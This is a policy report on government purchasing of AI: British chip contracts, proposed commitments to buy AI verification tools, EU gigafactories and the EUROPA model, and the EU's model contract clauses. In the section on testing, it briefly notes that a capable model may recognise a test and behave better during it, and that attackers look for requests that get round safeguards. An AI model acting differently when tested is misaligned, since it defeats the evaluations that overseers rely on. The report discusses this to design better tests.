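The department planned to award the contracts in the summer of 2026, but the government did not announce them until 6 December. They are worth £146.8 million and went to three companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Raconteur had pointed out after the June announcement that nothing guaranteed the money would go to British chips, but all three winners are British.

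The new chips are due to begin operating in early 2028. In July 2026 the government was still looking for a site to house them, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited organisations to offer one with up to 10 megawatts of power. The commitment has produced contracts, but it is far too early to judge the chips.

It isn't clear how much the promise changed. Fractile and OLIX had raised more than £320 million between them by June, over twice what the government will pay all three companies. They would probably have kept developing chips anyway, although having the government as a customer may help them win others. The government has also invested in both companies through its Sovereign AI fund, in Fractile's case a month before the announcement. Owning part of these companies gives it a reason to be lenient when their chips are tested.

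Chips JU, the EU's chip partnership, describes a plan for a competition open to any European company with a manufactured chip. A neutral platform would run identical workloads on every entry, and the best performers would then compete for real purchases.

Neither scheme is mainly about safety. The British specification rewards better performance, and Jensen and colleagues showed that cheaper computing power can make AI development safer or more dangerous. Safety may still benefit. Fractile's chief executive expects the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, to be among the users. The hardware plan also says that a public buyer can set expectations for security, and it includes a separate £18 million research programme on secure hardware, about an eighth of the value of the chip contracts. Part of this money will pay for a Secure Hardware Lab, which the Cabinet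 Office announced in *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). CHERI, a technology the plan favours, builds protection into the processor and can eliminate whole classes of software vulnerabilities. A future commitment could make such protection a condition of purchase, much as GSA did with airbags.

### Proposals to buy safety and verification tools

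The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists advance market commitments and public procurement among the incentives that could get companies to develop resilience measures, which help society withstand harm from AI. Its examples of current funding are mostly research programmes, grants and prizes. One is a DARPA programme that translates old software into a programming language less prone to security flaws. Another is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI systems that secure critical software.

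Tools for verifying agreements about AI look like good candidates for a promise to buy in advance. They would let one country check, for example, that another's data centre was not training a model prohibited by treaty. No such treaty exists yet, so the tools have almost no customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one type of verification hardware, and projects a further $2 million to $10 million for a somewhat broader category.

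Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verification for international coordination, and that about 15 engineers work on it full-time. Milton runs a company in the field and discloses that he would benefit from more funding. He asks the British government for grants and a verification team inside the AI Security Institute, and suggests using public supercomputers as test sites. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends prizes for verification tools, shared hardware for testing them and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

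A prize rewards the inventor but doesn't provide a customer afterwards. A promise to buy would, which matters a good deal when governments may be the only buyers. The sums are also modest, as Milton estimates that total spending so far is about a tenth of the British chip contracts.

But a promise to buy pays only if the product works, and a group of five engineers can't finance years of early research on that basis. Governments would first have to offer grants or research contracts, then commit to installing successful products in public data centres. Britain may already have a route for the first step in a £100 million scheme to buy research from AI start-ups. The UK government opened the scheme's first competitions in August 2026, with cyber and national security among the subjects.

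### Writing a test for "safe"

GSA could describe an airbag in a sentence and then count how often it worked. A buyer can likewise require that a vaccine produce a certain immune response, or that a chip complete a given task within a certain time. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for a safe general-purpose AI model, which is the main obstacle to promising to buy one.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a product passes *n* independent trials without a single failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly

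3/*n*.

For the 167 airbags, that is 1.8%. The same record would give little assurance about a model that answers a million requests a day, since a 1.8% failure rate would mean 18,000 failures daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure, which is feasible with automated testing.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and for AI this is the harder problem. Criminals will search for the one request that gets round a model's safeguards, whereas nobody plans a car crash to defeat the airbag. A developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Three million trials without a failure would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in the cases that matter most.

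Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that tests of dangerous capabilities are not mature enough for the role governments expect them to play. It wants harder tests that remain useful as models improve and can establish a serious risk as well as rule one out. Immature tests are a particular problem for a promise to buy in advance, because a test that looks demanding when officials sign may be trivial by the time a product arrives three years later, and the government would still have to pay.

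A government can avoid some of this by promising to buy a tool with a narrow job. Milton suggests that the AI Security Institute try to disguise training runs as ordinary use of a model, to test whether verification methods detect them. A purchase promise could require a tool to pass a similar test. For instance, the institute's experts could stage 200 disguised training runs and 200 ordinary workloads, and the tool would have to catch at least 190 of the disguised runs with no more than two false alarms. The government could keep the methods of disguise secret and change them every year, so that nobody could design the tool around the test.

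The government could also spread the payment over time. In the vaccine case, donors paid the premium on each dose, so a company earned it only while it kept supplying. Similarly, a supplier of verification tools could receive part of the price when its tool first passes and the rest over five years, provided it keeps passing. The supplier would carry more risk and want a higher price, but the government would not pay in full for a tool that worked only once.

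### How large a customer governments are

The American government bought all the microchips in 1962, but its share of AI sales today is far smaller. Federal AI contracts came to just over $2 billion in fiscal 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the total has surely grown since. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If federal spending on AI had tripled since 2022 and all of it went to OpenAI, it would make up about 12% of that revenue.

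In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling limits what the government may spend but doesn't commit it to spending anything. Even the full $200 million would equal just a day and a half of OpenAI's current revenue. A developer with that revenue would lose money on such an agreement if it had to apply the Pentagon's safety conditions to everything it sells and doing so cost more than 0.4% of its other annual sales.

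Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google set a price of 47 cents per agency. The companies evidently wanted something other than revenue, such as familiarity among federal staff, a reputation for being good enough for government, or a better position when larger contracts came up.

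These deals saved the taxpayer money but gave the government little leverage, because a buyer paying a dollar has almost no payment to withhold. OpenAI's offer was for one year, after which agencies would have to agree a new price with a supplier whose tools their staff had got used to. This reverses the hold-up problem, because the buyer has now made the investment it can't recover. An agency can limit the damage by keeping its data and procedures easy to move to another model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed that issues other than price can also disrupt such an arrangement.

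European spending is harder to add up. The European Commission has aimed to put about €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes, but most of that is grants rather than purchases. If Europe's public authorities spent 1% of their purchasing budgets on AI, that would be €26 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's revenue in November 2026, ignoring the exchange rate. This spending would be spread over 250,000 buyers, so none would have much influence alone, but they would have more if they adopted a common set of safety conditions.

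A government's contracts can be negligible to one supplier and vital to another. If the three British chip companies shared their contracts equally, each would get about £49 million, which is about 30% of the £165 million Fractile raised in its May 2026 funding round. Fractile could therefore design its chips to meet a condition that Nvidia would ignore.

### Influence that money doesn't buy

The federal government's purchase of 5,000 Ford cars made airbags respectable, and insurers with a financial interest in fewer injuries followed. This suggests that a buyer's influence doesn't depend only on how much it spends. The Air Force's small open awards also seem to have reassured investors. An AI developer may accept some testing that a contract's value wouldn't justify if banks and hospitals treat the government's approval as a reason to buy. This depends on approval being hard to get, because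 a hospital learns very little from a developer's place on the list if every major developer can sell to the government for a dollar.

A government's expertise in national security may be worth more to AI developers than its money. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the commitment was voluntary and its effectiveness remained to be seen. According to Milton, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Anthropic probably wanted testers who understood both AI and cyber-attacks, and few organisations have such people. Britain can hardly have earned the access as a customer, given how little any government spends.

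Shared standards could extend this influence to governments without large budgets or their own testing institutes. If many public buyers ask for the same test results, a developer can prepare them once for all of them. Complying then costs less per sale, and a developer that refuses loses more sales. If each buyer asks for something different, a developer may well decide that the small ones aren't worth the effort.

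A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it at any time. A contract can give the government the right to test each new version for as long as the contract lasts, and that right is just as binding if the price is a dollar. A developer will agree to a one-dollar contract only if it has other reasons to want the government as a customer.

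## European public money for supercomputers and large AI models

The EU makes its largest purchases of AI computing power through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. When the EU pays for a large model's computing, it takes on some of the developer's sunk cost.

### Who pays for a shared supercomputer

EuroHPC pays up to half the price of each of its most powerful supercomputers and owns the machine, while the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. Each side gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. If EuroHPC has paid half, it allocates half the machine's time to researchers and companies that apply from across the participating countries, and the host side allocates the other half.

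*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the EU's contribution to EuroHPC at up to €4.1 billion and requires participating countries to at least match it. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). One of them, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing power as 24,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips often used as a unit of measurement.

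EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI Factories in 16 countries. These centres combine a supercomputer suited to AI with help for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion. According to the Council's regulation, larger facilities are needed because even the most advanced AI Factories can develop mainly mid-sized models.

### Gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a data centre big enough to train and run very large models. In February 2025 the EU planned to mobilise €20 billion for up to five, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. When EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to seven sites and about €30 billion. Groups of companies and other investors will build and run the sites. The terms in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*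 (2026), which counts chips in H100 equivalents.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Most EU money per site for expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

The participating countries must at least match each EU payment, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. Private investors are supposed to provide the other €20 billion. But only the first phase has a firm EU budget, of €1 billion across the seven sites. The EU's remaining €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed on.

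### A promise to buy computing time

The regulation let EuroHPC either pay for part of a gigafactory's computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. The think tank Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the tender uses the second option. EuroHPC will therefore be a customer of the gigafactories and won't own any part of them.

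The companies have to finance construction themselves. Public authorities pay for computing time only once a site is running, at an agreed price over a period such as five years. This is pull funding, much like the British promise to buy AI chips. The agreement lets the companies show lenders that some of their future revenue is guaranteed.

The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, a large site would need €5.9 billion of equipment, although EuroHPC estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost €4–5 billion or more. With €3.5 billion of equipment, the limit would be €595 million. If governments matched that exactly, public purchases would total €1.19 billion, about a third of the equipment's cost. The firm commitment to a large site is only €400 million, including the governments' half.

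These guarantees help the owners of data centres, but developers still face the sunk cost of failed training runs. The scheme's access rules address this problem by making the EU's computing time free for public bodies, small companies' innovation projects and research that certain EU programmes fund. The EU can also give free time to developers of open frontier models, whom it would choose through a Europe-wide competition. The free time works as push funding for all these users.

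The first phase's €2 billion of EU and national money buys a modest amount of computing. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, it would buy a billion chip-hours, enough to run about 23,000 chips continuously for five years. That is roughly equivalent to one more JUPITER. The true figure is probably lower because EuroHPC is also buying software and technical support.

That capacity will also be spread over seven sites. Training a large model requires thousands of chips in one place at the same time, and a gigafactory only has to make its best efforts to provide that many together.

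### Bids and deadlines

By early December 2026 EuroHPC had not chosen any gigafactory sites. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but on 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The absence of offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies have little reason to submit a bid worth billions early.

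On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets and commit their share. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, had announced a bid by then (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

In July, EuroHPC expected to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. That would mean the second half of 2028 at best, and the February deadline makes that date harder for the medium sites to meet.

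### A month of American spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend much more in 2026. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion for gigafactories over several years, which is about $34 billion by DW's (2026) conversion. The four companies spent that much in about a month, and the equivalent of the first phase's €2 billion in about two days. Some of their spending went on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but the gap would still be very large without it.

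The AI company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, as many as a large gigafactory must have after its expansion. The first phase of a medium gigafactory could open in 2028 with barely more capacity than JUPITER has now. Yet in its regulation, the Council expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI Factories have. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but that won't raise the maximum the EU will pay.

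### EUROPA and the price of a frontier model

The EU also supports the development of particular models. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a European model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In June the European Commission announced in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) that EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, had won and would develop an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

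The main prize is computing time. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* puts it at up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total. Suppose, generously, that all of EuroHPC's machines together equal 100,000 H100s, about four times JUPITER. EUROPA would then have 2,500 chips. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a year of training comes to

2,500 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

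Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so this much computing is enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on some 13 trillion fragments. The competition encourages designs that use only some of the parameters at a time, which would let the same amount of computing process more text.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates. EUROPA's model could well be much better than GPT-4, because developers have since learned to get more out of the same computing power. But the competition was meant to produce models that could outperform the best in the world, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026). That is very unlikely on this budget. A large gigafactory with 100,000 chips could do ten times as much computing in three months,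 if it had no other customers.

A smaller European project, OpenEuroLLM, released its first model, Prelude 9B, in December 2026. The model is meant to start a family of open and transparent models, according to Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026). It has about 9 billion parameters, a small fraction of what the Grand Challenge requires.

### Independence and demand

Supporters of this spending mostly argue for independence. In a 2025 speech quoted by Open Future, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence". The EU depends on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). A government that relies on American models could lose access to them in a political dispute, and owning some capacity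 is reasonable insurance against that.

The gigafactories provide only part of this insurance, because their chips will still come from America (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports a hope that steady public demand will encourage companies to design processors in Europe. The tender encourages bidders to consider European chips for the second phase if they are good enough by then. It is firmer about software, expecting bidders to have a European-controlled system running within four years of opening.

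Open Future doubts that Europe has enough demand for sites of this size. Bidders have to show that they have customers, but these can be American cloud companies, and the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the sovereignty rules. The companies big enough to fill a gigafactory are likely to include some that Europe wants to depend on less. To limit this, the tender requires a plan to bring in more European customers over time. Whether such a plan works will depend on the European AI industry, and an operator with loans to repay can't leave capacity unused indefinitely while that industry grows.

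The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports the gigafactories but asks EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it chooses the winners. These companies would benefit from cheaper computing and from rules that favour them over foreign rivals, so their support is unsurprising. It suggests some European demand for the computing, but does not indicate how much of it the companies would pay for.

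### A public laboratory like CERN

Some researchers want a single public AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned for one since 2018. The laboratory would own its computers, employ its own scientists and decide what to publish. It would be much closer to the government-led project that Naudé and Dimitri had in mind than the gigafactories are.

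The strongest practical argument for the laboratory is that it would concentrate public money and computing capacity. The €10 billion of public money would pay for about two gigafactories without private investors, not counting electricity and staff. The laboratory could use all of that capacity for one project and spend months on safety research, without having to find commercial customers. But governments would have to agree on where to put the laboratory, whereas the current plan wins their support by offering sites to at least seven countries.

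CERN is also an imperfect template for a public AI laboratory. It can publish its results freely because they are of little use to criminals or foreign armies. A laboratory near the frontier of AI would have to keep some of its work secret, and the more it kept secret, the more it would resemble another competitor. In the race models discussed earlier, an extra competitor usually increases the danger, although a cautious and very well-funded public one can reduce it.

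EUROPA is probably too far behind the leaders to affect their behaviour. The gigafactories could affect the race more if American frontier developers rented space in them. European guarantees would then have helped to build more computing power for companies already in the race, so the conditions attached to it matter.

### What developers have to do in return

EUROPA's terms are fairly good on transparency. Anyone will be able to download the model and test it without the developer's permission, which is more access than most public contracts provide. Models given free computing time under the gigafactory rules must also be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. But a developer can't take back an open model if someone later finds a dangerous ability in it. This risk is small as long as the model is no more capable than others already available.

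The Commission's announcement of the award mentions openness, languages and size, but no safety tests. Those are more likely to come from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. EUROPA's model would probably exceed that threshold, and its developer would then have to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer would have the same duty without the award.

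Commercial customers of a gigafactory face fewer demands. EuroHPC wants companies to bring their most sensitive work there, so the tender stresses that customers must keep exclusive control of their data and AI models. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn what they are building. A public oversight body will monitor what kinds of users a site has, and it must approve any access agreement with a non-European company that raises security concerns. The screening also applies to capacity rented out by American cloud companies. It covers who the users are and whether they threaten European interests, but not how they test their models.

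The clearest cooperation is among the buyers. Eighteen member states are taking part in the joint purchase, and EuroHPC signs contracts on their behalf, an arrangement that is unusual for European public buyers. In April 2026, EuroHPC also opened a call to fund coordination among the AI Factories. The call's aims include trustworthiness and compliance.

The terms provide less clearly for cooperation among developers. Domyn (2026) describes its group as the sole winner of the Grand Challenge, so the partners will work together but have no other winner to share safety research with. If the Commission had chosen two or three winners, it could have required them to exchange test results as a condition of receiving computing time. But each would have had less computing power, and EUROPA already has little.

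The regulation lets EuroHPC's governing board set special access rules for strategic projects and for security, which the board could use to reserve computing time for safety research. If it reserved 5% of the public time in the first phase, researchers would get computing time worth €100 million. That is several times Milton's estimate of what the world has spent so far on research into verifying AI agreements. The board could also require recipients of free computing time to publish safety tests, a condition that small companies and universities would have good reason to accept.

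## The European Union's standard contract terms for AI

EuroHPC asks its customers very little about how they test their models. Public bodies that buy finished AI systems can ask for much more. Since 2023 they have had a free template for this, a set of standard clauses that a hospital or a city can attach to its contract with an AI supplier.

### From Amsterdam to a European template

In 2018, the City of Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms. In *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the lawyer Jeroen Naves combined these terms with the draft AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. More than forty experts from public bodies, universities and suppliers reviewed the clauses, according to Living-in.EU's *New version of Procurement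 Clauses of AI now available*.

The current version dates from February 2025 and follows the AI Act as adopted. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a full form for high-risk systems and a light form for systems that are not high-risk but could still harm people, along with a commentary. Buyers can also use the light form for simpler algorithms that don't legally count as AI, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* (2025).

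Both forms are voluntary. The Commission supported the work, but the clauses carry a disclaimer that they are a working document and not its official position. They make up only part of a contract, and payment, delivery dates and general liability belong in the main agreement.

The 2025 revision made a documented quality-management system and a formal check that the product meets the clauses standard in the full form, where both had been optional. It also loosened the full form by making the duty to help explain individual decisions optional. That duty is still standard even in the light form, whose Finnish edition is the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025).

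### What a city would receive

Suppose a city wants software that scores benefit claims for fraud risk, to help its staff decide which ones to investigate. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the city should probably use the full version of the European Commission's clauses, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It attaches them to its contract and fills in the annexes.

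Before delivery, the supplier has to identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker stopping a family's payments because of a high score without looking into the claim. The supplier has to reduce these risks through design where it can, and test the software against thresholds set in advance. If the city asks, the supplier must also run tests in the city's own environment. The city receives a written record of the risks, measures and tests, and every later version of that record. But the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has a financial incentive to decide that it is.

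The training data must be relevant, reasonably representative and as free of errors as possible, and the supplier must check them for bias. This check is very important in fraud detection, because if investigators used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, the records will contain more fraud from those neighbourhoods, and the software may learn to flag everyone who lives there. The city would receive a description of where the data came from and how the supplier selected, labelled and cleaned them. It could also ask for the data sets, unless an annex says otherwise. The city keeps the rights to any data it provides, and the supplier can't use them for other products without permission. Chinese facial-recognition companies, by contrast, could use what they learned from police footage in commercial software.

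The software comes with technical documentation and instructions for use. The technical documentation describes the design choices and the computing power used in development, and includes signed test reports, with enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the software meets the clauses. The instructions state the software's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

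The software also has to record events automatically in logs. The supplier stores the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends. If a claimant complains in 2029 about a score from 2028, the city should be able to find out what the software did. Real-time access to the logs is optional.

The human oversight clauses require the supplier to build in ways for staff to understand the system's limits, overrule a score and stop the system. They also mention automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A supplier can provide an override button, but a caseworker with eighty claims to clear by the evening may never press it, and only the city can change that.

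The clause on accuracy refers to a blank annex in which the city has to write the level it requires. A city without a statistician could easily ask for 99% accuracy and believe it had set a high standard, even though a program could meet it without catching any fraud. If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags anyone is right about the other 99,000. A useful program might flag 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, which would make it about 95% accurate overall. It would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the claims it sent for investigation would be honest. The city therefore needs separate limits for missed fraud and false alarms, and probably for different groups of claimants too.

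If the city includes the optional clause on explanations, the supplier must help it explain to a claimant what part the software played in a decision, and must provide the technical information behind a particular score. Under a further option, the supplier must also provide the source code and the reasons for choosing a particular model. Leaving out the basic clause seems a mistake, because the AI Act gives people a right to have the authority explain many decisions based on high-risk systems, and the authority may be unable to do so without the supplier's help.

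The city can audit the supplier once a calendar year and after any substantial change to the software. The supplier has to answer questions, let the auditors interview its staff and give them access to its premises. The city may bring in an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The city pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but the supplier loses that fee if the audit finds that it broke the clauses. If the supplier doesn't fix the defects in time, it is in default and the city can use the remedies in the main contract.

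An optional clause also lets the city publish the documentation, for example in a public register of AI systems. Publishing it would do more for transparency than anything else in the template, because other cities and outside researchers could learn from one city's purchase. Suppliers with trade secrets will resist the clause, and frontier developers will probably resist it more than most.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the price covers all other work under the clauses. A careful supplier will therefore bid higher than one that plans to send the city a thin report, and will lose if the city chooses on price alone. As in Naudé and Dimitri's contract model, a lot depends on whether the buyer can tell real safety work from a convincing imitation.

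### What the AI Act requires, and when

Most of the full form follows duties that the AI Act will impose on suppliers of high-risk systems anyway. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The current dates below are in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the amending law, and in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary.

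| What the rules cover | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are on the market before the rules start | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

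The law gives high-risk systems meant for public authorities until 2030 only if they are already on the market when the rules start, though Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for all such systems. If the supplier launches its fraud software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the software doesn't have to meet the requirements until August 2030, almost three years later. A city that signs the full form gets much the same protection from the day of delivery, which is the best reason to use the clauses now.

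The contract will still add to the AI Act's requirements once they apply. Under the Act, the technical documentation is meant to show regulators that a system complies. The clauses also give the customer this documentation, along with the right to audit, to publish and to have the software tested in the customer's own environment. A city can use the light form for systems that the high-risk rules don't cover.

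A regulator has much stronger powers than a city over a supplier that refuses to cooperate. The amended Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enter the premises of some suppliers in the EU, copy their records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A city can only enforce its contract, and it may hesitate to do so if its benefits office depends on the software.

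### Models that arrive through a reseller

Many authorities will get a frontier model indirectly, from a software company that has built a product on it. The clauses fit this arrangement badly because they bind the supplier, here the software company, and the developer that trained the model has no contract with the authority.

The data clause assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the training data. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have this access, so it would be promising something it can't check. The audit clause lets auditors into the software company's offices, but not into the laboratory where the developer trained and tested the model. A substantial change entitles the city to new documents and another audit, but the software company may not know enough about the developer's latest version of the model to tell whether the change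 is substantial. The clauses do require the supplier to describe any outside model it used and the licence terms.

The AI Act covers part of this gap. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. When the high-risk rules start, the software company and the developer will also need a written agreement on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty.

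All of this information goes to the software company, so the city needs a contract term requiring the company to share it. The template would be better with a flow-down, a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, which is common in American government contracts. A developer is unlikely to hand over its training data at a city's request, but it might agree to give notice before it changes a model or to keep an old version running for six months, which would help a benefits office.

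A city takes a greater risk if it buys a general chatbot and uses it to score claims, because the city could then become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a supplier. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by providing documents, information about known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

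### Evidence of use

The group behind the clauses asks authorities that use them to report their use to Public Sector Tech Watch, an observatory of technology in government. By March 2025 the observatory had more than 900 examples of AI in the public sector, according to Inside Privacy. That number includes uses of AI whether or not their contracts contain the clauses, so it doesn't measure how many authorities have adopted them. The experts who reviewed the clauses in 2023 judged the wording and couldn't know how suppliers would behave under it.

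Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that buyers rarely turn ethical principles into explicit requirements, which leaves suppliers to decide how people can supervise a system. They base this on earlier research and collected no new data. If they are right, a contract template is useful simply because it reminds buyers to set these requirements.

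To evaluate the clauses in practice, researchers would compare contracts that contain them with similar ones that don't. They would check which documents each authority received and whether anyone read them. They should also count audits, since a right to audit has little effect if suppliers learn that no one uses it.

Private companies might also use the two forms. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a practical guide from an association of privacy professionals, recommends them to companies as a library of terms for particular risks.

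### Whether buyers can act as regulators

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* (2025) that contracts cannot do a regulator's job. He called the 2023 model clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" and found that the 2025 update changed almost nothing. The annexes on transparency, human oversight and accuracy are blank, and the cybersecurity annex gives only general aims.

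A buyer can fill in the annexes by referring to industry standards, negotiating with the supplier or asking bidders what they would offer. In each case, he argues, the buyer ends up accepting rules that the industry wrote. Only a highly skilled authority could write its own requirements, and it would hardly need the template. Less skilled authorities may believe that attaching the clauses has solved the problem.

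The accuracy example supports him, because the mistake it describes would be easy to make and hard for the city to notice. The delay to the AI Act also supports him, because he expected buyers to rely on technical standards, and late standards were one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

A second article by Sanchez-Graells, *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (2025), supports the point about skills. Britain's National Audit Office found that the government has too few people with digital commercial skills. A United Nations working group found that buyers have little time or room to question what AI suppliers tell them.

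Sanchez-Graells's other main objection is that regulating by contract lacks independence, because a public body must control both the supplier and its own use of the system. The city hopes the fraud software will save money, so it is badly placed to judge whether the software treats claimants fairly. He would give an independent authority the power to permit or refuse public purchases of AI and to certify the standards behind them.

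The objection about skills has reasonable answers. Sanchez-Graells himself writes that the clauses need a library of well-developed options for each annex. A few experts could write the accuracy annex for benefits-fraud software, and hundreds of cities could copy it. The terms can also be simple. In an example from Abbasi and colleagues, for a system that handles public cases, an official must be able to override every AI recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. Even a small town could check both requirements before accepting the software.

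A shared library would also help buyers ask for the same tests. The clauses give them a common structure, but the annexes are blank, so each buyer may still ask for something different.

Independent oversight is harder to secure by contract. An outside auditor helps, but the city chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to publish the conclusions. The AI Act's regulators are more independent, but they supervise suppliers and users and don't decide whether a city should buy a system.

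Sanchez-Graells is probably right that an independent body should examine the systems that many authorities buy. That body would also need scarce experts, but one good team is easier to hire than thousands of them. However, requiring its permission for every purchase could cause long delays in a market with 250,000 buyers. It would also know less than the city about how caseworkers use the scores, so the city would still need contract terms to cover that use.

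### The reform of procurement law

Authorities will buy AI under the 2014 rules until the Commission's Public Procurement Act becomes law. The Commission published its evaluation findings in October 2025, closed a consultation in January 2026 and expected to propose a law by the middle of that year, according to its *Revision public procurement directives* (2026). It proposed the Act on 9 September. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, which can take up to two years, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*. The new rules may therefore not pass until the second half of 2028.

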